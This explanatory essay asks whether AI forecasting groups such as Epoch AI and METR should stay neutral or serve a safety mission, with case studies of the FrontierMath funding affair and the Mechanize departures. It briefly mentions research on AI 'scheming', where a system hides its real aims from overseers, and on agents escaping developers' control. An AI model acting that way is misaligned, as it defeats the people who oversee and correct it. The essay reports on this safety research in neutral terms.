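# Should AI forecasting organizations be neutral or serve a safety mission?

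## What AI forecasting organizations do and who pays for them

AI forecasting organizations measure trends in artificial intelligence, such as computing power, cost and test scores, and estimate what AI will be able to do and when. Only a handful have much influence. Most are nonprofits, and much of their money comes from donors who want to reduce the risks of AI. Their readers are far more varied and include hedge funds, government departments and people who want AI development stopped. The people who run, fund and read these organizations therefore disagree about whether forecasters should take no side on how fast AI ought to advance or work for the safety aims that many of their donors hold.

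### What they publish

The simplest product is a trend figure, the rate at which some measurable quantity grows. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in November in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research nonprofit Epoch AI, that the amount of AI computing capacity the world adds each quarter is doubling every nine months. That is growth of about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023.

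Test scores take more interpretation. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models, and Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude Fable 5.2, which the AI company Anthropic released on November 9, 2026, set a record of 174 on the index, beating the 169 held by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A five-point lead means little to an outsider, and Epoch's staff recently changed their statistics so that they can also express comparisons as probabilities. According to Bogaart and colleagues, Epoch now gives Astra a 72% chance of being more capable than Claude Opus 5.5 and a 99% chance of being more capable than Claude Fable 5.1.

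The best-known trend in the field comes from an organization whose main business is something else. METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, mainly evaluates AI models for danger. Its staff study whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents, the systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Along the way they publish the "time horizon". METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

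- METR has skilled people do most of the tasks in a set of over a hundred, mainly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take.
- It runs an AI agent on the same tasks, six times each.
- It fits an S-shaped (logistic) curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human completion time.
- The 50% time horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses one half.

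OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take an expert 90 minutes to three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. So the time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, though people often misread it as how long the model can work alone.

By May 2026 the tasks were too easy for the strongest models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on the abilities that matter for speeding up AI research. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).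 Progress stayed exponential on some abilities, but models did worse on work that required judgment. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations, its employees found none of the results useful.

A timeline is an estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of ability. The most discussed current timeline comes from the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on November 10, 2026, that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without any AI. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest among them, had given a 50% chance of it happening before 2029.

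Lifland and colleagues were most influenced by a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic is making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. They translated this into a 1.7-fold acceleration attributable to AI, kept only the runs of their forecasting model that matched it, and got a median date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. METR had said it would not be surprised by a true overall speed-up anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3-fold, so the new date depends a good deal on one rather uncertain number. A timeline relies far more on its makers' judgment than a count of chips does, so worries about the makers' opinions matter more for timelines.

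### The main bodies and their funders

The Forecasting Research Institute studies forecasting as a method and runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which its *Introducing LEAP* describes as a three-year survey of experts. Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the *AI Index*, a yearly compendium of AI data that officials and journalists cite heavily. HAI is a borderline case of a forecasting organization because the Index collects other people's measurements much more than it forecasts.

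Public information about who funds these organizations is uneven. Epoch AI's *Our funding* lists every donation of $70,000 or more. The AI Futures Project names one fund and mentions "a major individual donor". Open Philanthropy's grant page, *Forecasting Research Institute AI Progress Forecasting Panel*, identifies the backer of the institute's expert panel on AI. Business Data Solutions' *AI Index*, a reference wiki, lists the funders of the 2026 AI Index.

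| Organization | Main products | Stated aim | Main funders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data on chips, data centers and models; the Epoch Capabilities Index; the FrontierMath benchmark | Better public understanding of where AI is heading | Coefficient Giving; smaller donors; paying clients |
| METR | Evaluations of AI agents for danger; the time horizon | Evidence on capabilities and risks, so that the world avoids catastrophic mistakes | Foundations and individuals; no money from AI companies |
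| AI Futures Project | Timelines, scenarios, policy proposals | Help people make sense of what is coming and steer it in a better direction | Survival and Flourishing Fund; one major individual donor |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The LEAP expert survey; research on forecasting | Advance the science of forecasting for the public good | Open Philanthropy, for its AI expert panel |
| AI Index (Stanford HAI) | Annual report and data | Unbiased, rigorously vetted data on AI | Google, OpenAI, the US National Science Foundation, Open Philanthropy, Quid, Infosys |

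Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving in late 2025. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with given resources and the source of much AI safety funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which also concentrates on threats to humanity's future, has supported Epoch AI, METR and the AI Futures Project. Each of the five organizations has received money from at least one of these two grantmakers. Much of Epoch AI's money from Coefficient Giving has come as general support grants, which fund an organization as a whole rather than one project. With such grants, it is unusually unclear what the donor has paid for.

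AI companies, like safety donors, have a stake in this work. Google and OpenAI help pay for the AI Index, and Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) lists Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Google's James Manyika as members of the index's steering committee. Epoch AI has worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, and it keeps part of its funds in semiconductor and AI stocks. METR refuses money from AI companies but uses free access to their models. Each of these arrangements is a conflict of interest in the broad sense of a tie of money, career or friendship that could bias a judgment, or that a reasonable outsider would think could. The usual safeguard is editorial independence, the power to choose topics and publish findings without a funder's approval. Epoch AI lists it among the things it looks for before accepting a partner.

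The five also use one another's data. Epoch AI supplies data to the AI Index. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that the AI Futures Project originally anchored its forecasting model to METR's time horizons. The project's November forecast used both a METR report and the Epoch Capabilities Index. When several of these organizations agree that AI is moving fast, they are not independent sources, because an error at METR or Epoch AI would carry over into work that uses its data.

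### Why donors worried about AI pay for trend research

Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A donor who thinks AI poses such a risk could fund technical safety research or lobbying, and it is not obvious why they would fund a chart of chip production instead.

Donors pay for forecasts partly because their plans depend on when AI will be able to replace AI researchers. If that could happen in 2027, a ten-year research program is nearly worthless and emergency measures are very valuable. If the date is 2045, the program may be the best use of the money. Donors therefore need the forecast for their own decisions, whatever anyone else does with it. The Forecasting Research Institute argues more generally that every decision rests on some prediction, so more accurate predictions should lead to better decisions.

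METR gives a reason more specific to AI. It argues that the world needs early warnings based on evidence, because events could move too quickly for anyone to respond once the danger is plain. Epoch AI's director, Jaime Sevilla, argued in *What is Epoch?* (2025) that most information about AI will by default stay with the few people who build it, while policymakers, journalists and outside researchers get a limited and delayed view. A donor who wants governments to be able to act therefore has reason to fund work that closes that gap. Open Philanthropy apparently reasoned in a similar way, since it filed its grant for the expert panel under risks from advanced AI, even though the panel was also to forecast ordinary matters such as adoption and economic impact.

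Once the figure is public, though, the donor cannot choose who uses it. An investor, for example, can use the nine-month doubling in new computing capacity as a guide to demand for chips and electricity. A regulator whose rules apply to models above some amount of training computation can use it to judge how soon many more developers will exceed that threshold. A campaigner who wants a pause can treat it as evidence that little time is left to get one. All three may accept the same number and disagree completely about what to do, because a growth rate doesn't establish whether the growth is good.

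AI forecasting organizations have varied users. Epoch AI's clients include the investment firms Bridgewater Associates and Sequoia Capital Global Equities, the European Union's AI Office, and the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Fox points out in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that METR's chart is a key reference for the *International AI Safety Report*, which synthesizes the science for policymakers. Engineers and businesspeople have also reposted the chart repeatedly on social media, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. In the post that carried their 2027 forecast, Lifland and colleagues also called for companies to pause frontier AI development or slow it substantially.

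### What "neutral" can mean

This mismatch between who pays and who reads leads to two models of AI forecasting organization. A neutral information provider takes no side on whether AI should advance faster or slower and recommends no policy. A safety-mission organization chooses projects according to whether they reduce the risks of AI. These definitions describe what an organization stands for and how it chooses projects, not whether its figures are honest.

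People who argue about neutrality often mean different things by it, and at least four need keeping apart.

*No policy advocacy* means that the organization does not lobby or recommend laws. Epoch AI accepts this limit but still describes what a policy would do. For example, it might estimate how many developers a computing threshold would cover and note that the threshold must rise for the rule to stay narrow. The AI Futures Project has not made this commitment, and its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* illustrates a recommendation to US policymakers.

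*No view on acceleration.* Acceleration means making AI capabilities arrive sooner than they otherwise would, intentionally or not. An organization could take no side on legislation and still hold an institutional view that AI is coming too fast. Epoch AI calls itself "decidedly neutral" on whether AI progress is good and reports that its staff are split.

*Not tailoring findings* means publishing what the data show, whichever side that helps. An organization that fails this test produces slant, a consistent lean in its estimates toward one conclusion, intended or not. Advocates can pass the test, and having no declared cause doesn't guarantee passing it. Lifland and colleagues, for instance, reported that even their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance to the acceleration that METR's report implied. They deserve credit for this, though the admission did them little harm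 because the error made their warning more urgent. Honest people can also differ over how much evidence to require before publishing an alarming estimate, because a false alarm and a missed warning do different kinds of harm. Philosophers call the risk of harm from wrongly accepting or rejecting a claim "inductive risk."

A forecasting organization could be neutral in the sense that its work neither speeds up nor slows down AI. Probably no widely read forecaster can promise this, because a good benchmark gives developers a target, and a steep trend line may attract investment or provoke regulation.

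Epoch AI is neutral in some of these senses and not in others. It has no official view on acceleration and recommends no policy. But OpenAI commissioned it to build FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, and it has also studied the bottlenecks to building larger AI systems and the scaling laws that relate a model's performance to its size, data and computation. Epoch AI concedes that much of this research may help advance the state of the art, but says it picks projects for their value to public understanding and accepts the side effects in either direction.

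### Three positions

- An AI forecasting organization should be a neutral information provider, taking no side on acceleration and leaving its readers to decide what the figures call for.
- It should be loyal to the safety aim of the donors who sustain it, and choose what to study and publish by whether the result reduces risk.
- It should declare a safety aim openly, and hold its estimates to public data and methods that a reader who rejects the aim can still check.

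## The dispute over Epoch AI, 2022 to 2026

People began arguing about these positions in public mainly because of events at Epoch AI in the first half of 2025. Epoch apologized for keeping quiet about OpenAI's role in its best-known benchmark. A co-founder and three colleagues then left for a startup that aims to automate all work, and Epoch's director wrote that the organization takes no side on whether AI progress is good. Many critics had thought of Epoch as an AI safety organization. Whether that was reasonable depends partly on how its founders introduced it.

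### The launch in 2022

Epoch grew out of a group of volunteers who started collecting data on machine learning models in 2021, according to Epoch AI's *Making sense of AI*. In mid-2022, seven founders announced it as a research organization on the Effective Altruism Forum, that movement's main discussion site. The founders were Jaime Sevilla (now Epoch's director), Tamay Besiroglu, Lennart Heim, Pablo Villalobos, Eduardo Infante-Roldán, Marius Hobbhahn and Anson Ho.

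The founders wanted to clarify when and how "transformative" AI would arrive, meaning AI that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did. They planned to gather data on past trends and build quantitative models to project them forward. They hoped the results would inform decisions by grantmakers, policymakers and technical researchers.

That description contains no promise to reduce existential risk or to be neutral. Epoch's ties to other organizations were more suggestive of a safety mission. Its founders named Open Philanthropy as a close collaborator, and one of their two outside advisers, Tom Davidson, worked there. Rethink Priorities, a research group with roots in the same movement, was Epoch's fiscal sponsor, meaning an established charity that lends a new project its legal status. Epoch raised money on the forum in early 2023 and was still advertising jobs there in December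 2024. A regular reader of the forum could easily have taken Epoch for a safety organization, even if no one there had said it was one.

In the comments under the announcement, one reader asked how Epoch decided what to analyze and how to present it, since research on the benefits of larger models could do harm by exciting people about building them. *The Economist* had already covered the team's work under the title "The blessings of scale". Epoch's staff routinely told one another what they intended to publish, and the reader asked how often anyone objected.

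An Epoch staff member recalled three long discussions about particular publications, none of which led to a substantial change. In at least three other cases, the team had dropped a project or cut some information, partly to avoid drawing attention to a topic. The same person thought that the AI safety community had become too secretive, and that talk of scaling was unlikely to make large companies invest much more than they already had reason to. So in its early days Epoch held back a little material because of what others might do with it, as a safety-mission organization would. This does not fit easily with Epoch's later account of itself.

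### FrontierMath

In November 2024 Epoch released FrontierMath, a benchmark of unpublished and very hard mathematics problems. Models such as GPT-4 and Gemini solved fewer than 2% of them. More than 60 mathematicians had written problems, for roughly $300 to $1,000 each. They signed confidentiality agreements, and Epoch asked them not to discuss the problems by email or work on them in common online editors. Epoch took these precautions because a model that had seen the answers could score well from memory rather than ability.

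On December 20 OpenAI announced a new model, o3, with a FrontierMath score of 25.2%, up from the previous record of 2.0%. A few hours earlier Epoch had revised its paper on the benchmark to thank OpenAI for its "support in creating the benchmark". None of the four previous versions had mentioned OpenAI.

In January 2025 a contractor on the project published *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* on LessWrong, a discussion site where many people who worry about AI risk write. According to the contractor, Epoch had not actively told the mathematicians about OpenAI's funding, even after the o3 announcement, and some named authors of the paper probably did not know about it. Most contributors believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would run the test. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* that the confidentiality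 agreements covered only the problems.

Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, which followed within days, gives the terms:

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems, the core of the benchmark, and owns them.
- OpenAI has the problems and their solutions, except for 50 "holdout" problems, for which it would receive only the questions.
- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results, but it needs OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
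- Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI publicly. It asked before the November release and got an answer only shortly before the o3 announcement.

Fortune (2025) put the last point more bluntly, reporting that OpenAI had apparently instructed Epoch to tell nobody until the day of o3's unveiling.

Epoch's explanations did not all agree. Besiroglu, by then associate director, first told the contractor that the contract had "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing who was paying and who had access to the data. Epoch later clarified that the contract had never stopped it from telling contributors that *an* AI company was the sponsor, but that it hadn't done so systematically. Besiroglu also wrote that Epoch had told some mathematicians about funding from an AI lab without naming it. In June, Sevilla wrote that Epoch had disclosed the OpenAI relationship to contributors who explicitly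 asked. It isn't clear which account is right. In either case, a mathematician who didn't ask could easily have worked for OpenAI without knowing it.

There was similar confusion over the holdout problems. These would let Epoch check OpenAI's scores using problems whose solutions OpenAI had never seen. Besiroglu described them as a safeguard already in place, but at about the same time Epoch's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, wrote that the team was still developing them and that Epoch could not vouch for o3's score until it had run its own test. Glazer personally believed the score was legitimate.

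Most people's first worry was that OpenAI had trained o3 on the answers. Besiroglu said there was a verbal agreement against this, and several readers were amazed that Epoch had not got it in writing. One of the contributing mathematicians replied that a written promise wouldn't be very reassuring either, because outsiders would struggle to check that OpenAI had kept it and developers often train on test data without noticing. Nat McAleese of OpenAI then said that the company had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o1 or o3 "at all". The contractor, who had passed on a rumor that OpenAI used the problems for validation, accepted that this was wrong and misleading if McAleese was right. The timing also supports OpenAI's account, since Epoch seems to have started collecting problems only a few months before o3 appeared.

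Some critics had a different concern, which a ban on training would not remove. A company that has both the questions and the answers can score hundreds of small experimental models and keep the changes that raise the score. Sending each finished model to Epoch would show the company how good that model is, but would help far less in improving the next one. On this view, people who thought they were helping to build a warning system for dangerous AI had given OpenAI a tool for building AI faster. One commenter who laid out this argument in detail still guessed that FrontierMath did more good by informing the world than harm by speeding up AI.

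Several others said they could tolerate OpenAI's funding and even its access, and objected only to the concealment. The contractor added that many people will accept lower pay from a nonprofit funded mainly by Open Philanthropy grants than for a job commissioned by OpenAI.

Much of this has nothing to do with whether AI should go faster or slower. Someone who wants AI as soon as possible also needs to know that one of the companies being tested owns the benchmark. The affair counted against Epoch both as a neutral source and as a safety organization, which may be why people who agreed on little else criticized it.

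Besiroglu conceded that Epoch should have made openness with the mathematicians a non-negotiable part of the deal. Epoch promised that in future it would tell contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part, and would publish such arrangements itself. It continued to work with OpenAI, which had already commissioned a harder set of problems, called Tier 4, that OpenAI would also own. In June, Epoch committed to keeping ownership of future benchmarks and offering AI companies equal access to them. It acknowledged that OpenAI's exclusive access had "diminished confidence" in FrontierMath results for OpenAI's own models.

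### Mechanize

Three months after the apology, on April 17, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) introduced a startup in *Announcing Mechanize, Inc* that aims at "the full automation of the economy". Matthew Barnett and Ege Erdil had been researchers at Epoch alongside Besiroglu. They planned to build simulated workplaces in which AI agents learn whole jobs by trial and error, including long tasks with no clear criteria for success. They noted that workers worldwide earn about $60 trillion a year, and wrote that they wanted to bring about the abundance from automation "as soon as possible". Mechanize's founders were trying to accelerate AI, whereas with FrontierMath acceleration was at most a side effect. Their investors included Nat Friedman, who had earlier paid for the pilot version of FrontierMath.

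Accounts differ on how many people left. The announcement has three signatories, and the same three were named in the discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum. In its June 2025 statement, Epoch counted Besiroglu "and three other employees", which makes four. Both figures can be right if Mechanize had three founders and a fourth Epoch employee, whom Epoch does not name, left with them or soon after. Four is the better figure because it is more recent and comes from the employer. Dyos (2025) reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that Barnett had already left by the time of the announcement, while Besiroglu and Erdil planned to stay "for another month or so".

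The reaction was quick and often bitter. Holly Elmore, executive director of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, called Besiroglu a traitor. Another X user took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding directly into work on more capable AI. On the Effective Altruism Forum, the person who started the discussion thought it was bad that alumni of a "safety-focused" organization were now shortening AI timelines. Epoch had reposted the announcement and wished the founders well, which some readers took as a tacit endorsement. Some critics accused the founders of betraying the donors who had paid for Epoch's work.

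Other people on the forum asked whether Epoch had ever been a safety organization. The question was reasonable in the case of Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, none of whom had suddenly changed sides. For more than two years, Barnett had argued publicly against slowing AI down, and Besiroglu and Erdil had said on podcasts that they doubted the standard arguments for AI risk. The people who felt betrayed had mostly inferred the founders' opinions from where they worked. Dyos, writing for a general business audience, similarly called Epoch an industry "watchdog", a word that suggests a warier attitude toward AI companies than these three had.

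It was harder to tell whether Mechanize would use what its founders had made at Epoch. Barnett told critics that the company was a separate entity with separate money, and that it did not plan on "meaningfully" using benchmarks, datasets or tools from his earlier jobs. One critic observed that "meaningfully" could still allow a lot of use. Barnett answered that nobody had offered any evidence of misuse, which was true of that exchange. People also take their skills and knowledge with them when they leave, and no agreement about datasets would change that. In June Epoch said that when employees want to make money from work they did there, it might negotiate a deal with them at a fair price.

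A few commenters doubted that any of this would affect the pace of AI. Startups with enormous ambitions are common, and most of them fail. Mechanize now has a more ordinary business than automating the economy. It advertises for software engineers to build environments for training and testing coding agents. It is also recruiting a research engineer, at $500,000 a year, to build tests for misaligned behavior, work that many safety organizations also do.

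Marius Hobbhahn, one of Epoch's seven founders in 2022, had earlier left in the opposite direction, to create the AI safety organization Apollo Research. Apollo studies, among other things, "scheming", in which an AI system hides its real aims from the people overseeing it. In its June statement, Epoch cited both departures as evidence that it employs people with very different beliefs. The comparison is fair but limited. Two departures are a small sample, and Epoch names one co-founder who left for Apollo, compared with a co-founder and three employees who left for Mechanize.

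### Sevilla's personal views

In April 2025, during the dispute over Mechanize, Epoch's director, Sevilla, explained on X what he believed about AI in unusual detail.

He put a 15% chance on AI being net bad for humans. He wasn't very concerned about a violent AI takeover and worried more about concentration of power and "gradual disempowerment", in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over more of the work and decisions. His median date for nearly full automation of society was 2045, and he expected very significant benefits by 2030. He opposed export controls on AI technology and preferred to treat AI as a general-purpose technology that society adopts step by step. He thought it unlikely that anyone would robustly align AI. On balance, he supported faster development so that people could benefit sooner.

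Sevilla wrote that he "selfishly" cared about himself, his friends and his family benefiting from AI. He thought it could make a big difference to some of his older relatives whether explosive growth came in ten years or in twenty. He would not personally choose to have the world wait 100 years to cut the risk from 15% to 1%, because nearly everyone he knew would be dead by then. If the wait cut the risk by a factor of 100, he would seriously consider it. He did not think anyone faced such a choice, and he added that it should not be his place to make it for everyone.

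Some readers concluded that existential risk played little part in how Sevilla ran Epoch. Others replied that many safety researchers count gradual disempowerment as an existential risk, and that someone who gives AI a 15% chance of being bad for humanity hardly thinks it safe. The second group seems to have read him more accurately, since he did take the dangers seriously. He differed from most advocates of a slowdown in how much delay he thought a reduction in risk was worth, and in how openly he gave weight to the people he loves. Even some of his critics praised him for saying so, and suspected that other leaders in the field privately held similar opinions.

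On the Effective Altruism Forum, Sevilla said that these were not Epoch's views. "My personal views are different from my employees or our company," he wrote. He had helped start Epoch to get more evidence about AI and its risks, and had become more skeptical of the risks as he learned more. He thought a mix of opinions among the staff helped them work out what would happen. He argued that people who disagreed with him could still use Epoch's work, and cited *AI 2027* and *Situational Awareness*, two widely read forecasts of very rapid progress. Both relied heavily on Epoch's research, and he disagreed with both. He also corrected a rumor that he himself was leaving for Mechanize.

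In January, during the FrontierMath affair, he had already called slowing AI down a mistake. But relatively few people outside Epoch seem to have noticed his views until its staff founded a company on similar beliefs.

### The statement of June 2025

On June 5, 2025, Sevilla published *What is Epoch?*, which established Epoch's position as "decidedly neutral" on AI progress. Epoch would not recommend policies, but it encouraged staff to voice their own opinions.

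Sevilla also used the statement to answer complaints from the previous six months. He said that Epoch was not an AI development company or a company incubator, among other things. He described the departures for Apollo and Mechanize as a natural result of hiring people who disagree about AI. He did not say that Epoch would try to prevent another Mechanize, and its definition of neutrality would not require it to. For readers who thought Epoch's purpose was to reduce risk, this was probably the most important part of the statement, because it meant that the founding of Mechanize was not a failure by Epoch's own standards.

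### What has changed since

Epoch has kept to this position. On its *Funders* page, which lists grants as recent as October 2026, Epoch repeats the words "decidedly neutral" and answers "No" to the question of whether it lobbies or advocates for specific policies.

Epoch now says it was founded to help people understand AI "from a neutral perspective", and it lists "Stay impartial" among its commitments. In their 2022 announcement, the founders declared neither neutrality nor a safety mission. They wrote of supporting "AI strategy", a phrase that in their community usually meant working out how to make advanced AI go well. Epoch made its commitment to neutrality explicit only in 2025.

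The rules about money have changed more. In its review of 2025, Epoch AI (2026) reported that it had left its fiscal sponsor early that year and now had its own board, which includes Sevilla and Tom Davidson, the former adviser from Open Philanthropy. It had also begun to publish details of its funders, clients and conflicts of interest. In June 2025, Sevilla listed the questions Epoch asks about a possible partner, and full editorial independence was not among them. The current list includes it, along with a commitment to disclose any research sponsorship or data access agreement with industry.

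Epoch continued to work for AI companies after the FrontierMath affair. It delivered Tier 4 to OpenAI in 2025, with 20 of the 50 problems in the holdout set, compared with 50 of the original 300. This gives Epoch a proportionally larger private check, but with only 20 problems, a few answers can change the score considerably. OpenAI appears twice more among Epoch's clients for 2026, once for an audit of the FrontierMath data. In 2025, OpenAI's competitors xAI and Google DeepMind also each commissioned Epoch to evaluate their models' mathematical abilities, and METR paid for a new benchmark of long software projects.

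In October 2026 Epoch also started to audit other people's benchmarks. Stewart (2026) announced the series, Benchmark Reviews, in that month's issue of *The Epoch Brief*. It was meant to be a consistent source of information on benchmark quality. The same issue introduced InnovationEval, a test of whether frontier models can automate AI research and development, to which Epoch's short answer was "not yet".

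Some of Epoch's recent work directly concerns the dangers of AI. In November, Bogaart and colleagues reported a controlled test in which GLM 5.3, a model whose weights anyone can download, produced working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model worked backward from security fixes that had not yet reached users. A campaigner for stricter rules on such models could cite this result. Despite its critics' fears in 2025, Epoch's neutrality has not kept it from studying alarming subjects.

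Staff members also still discuss the risks under their own names. In *Debating RSI, the US-China Gap, and Jaggedness with JS Denain*, Lambert (2026) interviewed Jean-Stanislas Denain, who leads Epoch's insights team, about recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Denain did not think the figures OpenAI and Anthropic had published were strong evidence of imminent, self-sustaining acceleration, but he considered the possibility important enough to track. When Lambert asked how this related to existential risk, Denain gave his own view and stressed his uncertainty.

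## The case for neutrality about acceleration

Sevilla defended Epoch's position in the June 2025 statement and also in an online exchange with a critic, who had asked how Epoch's work was supposed to make the world better. His reasons add up to an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. Better shared evidence leads to better decisions. Epoch AI works on the belief that "if we all collectively know more about AI", decisions will improve on average.
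2. People on every side will use evidence only if its source is not campaigning. Epoch therefore wants to inform everyone "without pushing for one agenda".
3. Epoch's staff are "split" on whether advancing AI will benefit society, so the organization cannot honestly speak with one voice.
4. It should therefore take no side on whether AI ought to advance faster.

In the first premise, Sevilla is betting that more knowledge does more good than harm on average. He does not expect to agree with every decision that Epoch's data informs. The data might lead an investor to pay for a bigger data center, or a regulator to block it.

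This bet looks better for some kinds of research than others. AI companies already know how many chips they are buying, so they learn fairly little from a public count, while a government ministry learns a great deal. But the companies may be the readers who can do the most with a study of what is holding back larger AI systems. Sevilla openly accepted this downside, telling the critic that FrontierMath and a paper on distributed training had plausibly sped up AI development.

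One reader of the June statement objected that three members of Epoch's staff had just made an "incredibly bad decision", presumably the founding of Mechanize, although they knew far more about AI than the average person. This won't persuade anyone who likes Mechanize, but the problem is more general. Information helps people get what they want, and people want different things from AI. So the first premise also assumes that the people who use the figures well will outweigh those who use them badly. A neutral organization can hardly defend that assumption in detail, because it would have to say which uses are bad.

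The second premise is too strong, because METR is open about its safety aim and its chart still circulates widely. A more believable version is that a campaigning source loses some readers, especially those who dislike its conclusions. It would take experiments to find out how many. Even this weaker version gives Epoch a reason to stay out of campaigns, since the safety community has the most trouble reaching those readers by other means.

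### Why Epoch said little about risk

An organization can take no side on acceleration and still talk constantly about the dangers of AI. Epoch did not do this, at least when Sevilla answered his critic. The critic had complained that the speakers on an Epoch podcast about AI replacing human workers within five to ten years never even hinted at the risks.

Sevilla replied that Epoch's managers were choosing not to publicly discuss risks or work on measuring them. He was speaking for himself and warned that other managers might not endorse his account. He gave several reasons. The managers held different beliefs about AI risk, which made it hard to communicate from a consensus. They thought talking about risk would alienate stakeholders skeptical of it. He also said the evidence about risk was weaker than they were comfortable writing about.

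The point about evidence is an ordinary research standard, and it could stop being a reason for neutrality. Sevilla said that Epoch might talk more about risks if it gathered more evidence or built better tools for discussing them. Epoch's recent test of an AI model that attacked the Firefox browser is consistent with this, since the subject was alarming but Epoch's staff could measure the result.

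Avoiding a topic for fear of alienating skeptics is harder to reconcile with neutrality, because one group's expected reaction then influences what Epoch publishes. Most people would call a safety organization slanted if it avoided the topic of slow AI progress because it might put off worried supporters. Epoch can answer that it leaves out a topic but doesn't alter any findings, which is a real difference. But silence can also mislead, as the critic's defenders pointed out, if listeners conclude that well-informed people are not worried.

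The third premise, disagreement among the staff, justifies less than Sevilla concluded. It supports having no official position on acceleration, but it doesn't support saying little about risk. Sevilla described the staff as a mixture of very worried and skeptical people, and said nobody at Epoch was dismissive of the risk. Epoch could have published that shared view, along with the range of opinions where the staff disagreed.

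Sevilla also rejected some stakeholders' suggestion that Epoch first gain influence and then use it to speak publicly about AI risk. He was uncomfortable with this and told people to expect Epoch to communicate about risk about as much as before, even as it grew. He seems clearly right, even if one wants Epoch to warn people. Such a plan would be hard to keep secret among funders and staff. Once readers heard of it, they would have reason to doubt both the warnings and Epoch's earlier figures, since Epoch would have used the figures to build trust for the warnings.

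He said readers could instead expect Epoch to discuss abstractions it had studied, such as the possibility that biological humans will own a shrinking share of the economy. That could happen through an AI takeover or a peaceful transition, and Epoch could analyze it with moderate confidence without saying which was more likely.

### Pielke's roles for experts

Roger Pielke Jr., who studies the use of science in politics, set out four roles for experts in his book *The Honest Broker*. Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, the book's closing chapter, argued that scientists have a choice about whether and how to engage in politics, and that each of the roles has its place. In a later online series with the same title, Pielke described them roughly like this:

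- A *pure scientist* does research and has no wish to engage with policy. Pielke doubts that many such people exist, because funders expect relevance.
- A *science arbiter* answers factual questions for decision makers, as expert advisory committees do.
- An *issue advocate* tries to narrow the available choices, often to a single preferred one.
- An *honest broker of policy alternatives* clarifies the available choices or adds to them. Pielke compares this to a travel website, which shows people where they could go and leaves the decision to them.

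Pielke adds a fifth figure, the *stealth issue advocate*, who campaigns while posing as a pure scientist or an arbiter. He thinks that open advocacy is healthy in a democracy, but that stealth advocacy is the fastest way to politicize science.

Epoch is mostly a science arbiter, willing to estimate what a computing threshold would cover. An honest broker would compare the threshold with other options, such as export controls, licensing, a pause or no new rules, and work out what each would probably do. It might also propose an option nobody had considered. Like Epoch, it wouldn't recommend any of them, but its main work is to widen the choice of policies. Epoch discusses the consequences of a policy only occasionally, so people who praise it as an honest broker are crediting it with work it mostly doesn't do.

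Pielke also distrusts experts who call themselves "science communicators" and say they only want to improve public debate, because people who have not thought further about their role easily slip into stealth advocacy. This warning fits Epoch well, since Sevilla described its purpose in similar terms, as raising the standards of conversation and decision making elsewhere. But Epoch's managers have thought about their role a good deal, and Sevilla turned down the strategy of gaining influence first and campaigning later, which would have been a clear case of stealth advocacy.

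Pielke's scheme gives a reason for some organizations to be neutral, but not for all of them to be, because he wants all four roles filled. He observes that highly political issues rarely lack advocates, while arbiters and brokers need institutions to support them. He also thinks committees do both jobs better than individuals, because everyone has biases and few people know everything relevant. Epoch gets part of this advantage from having a staff with mixed opinions. But Pielke has in mind authoritative bodies with close connections to policymakers, and a nonprofit that hires its own researchers doesn't quite fit that description.

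### The objection from inductive risk

Many philosophers would say that the pursuit of neutrality rests on a mistake, because research that affects policy can't be free of values. They reject the *value-free ideal*, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying a scientific finding. The best-known objection to this ideal concerns inductive risk, the harm that mistaken conclusions can do.

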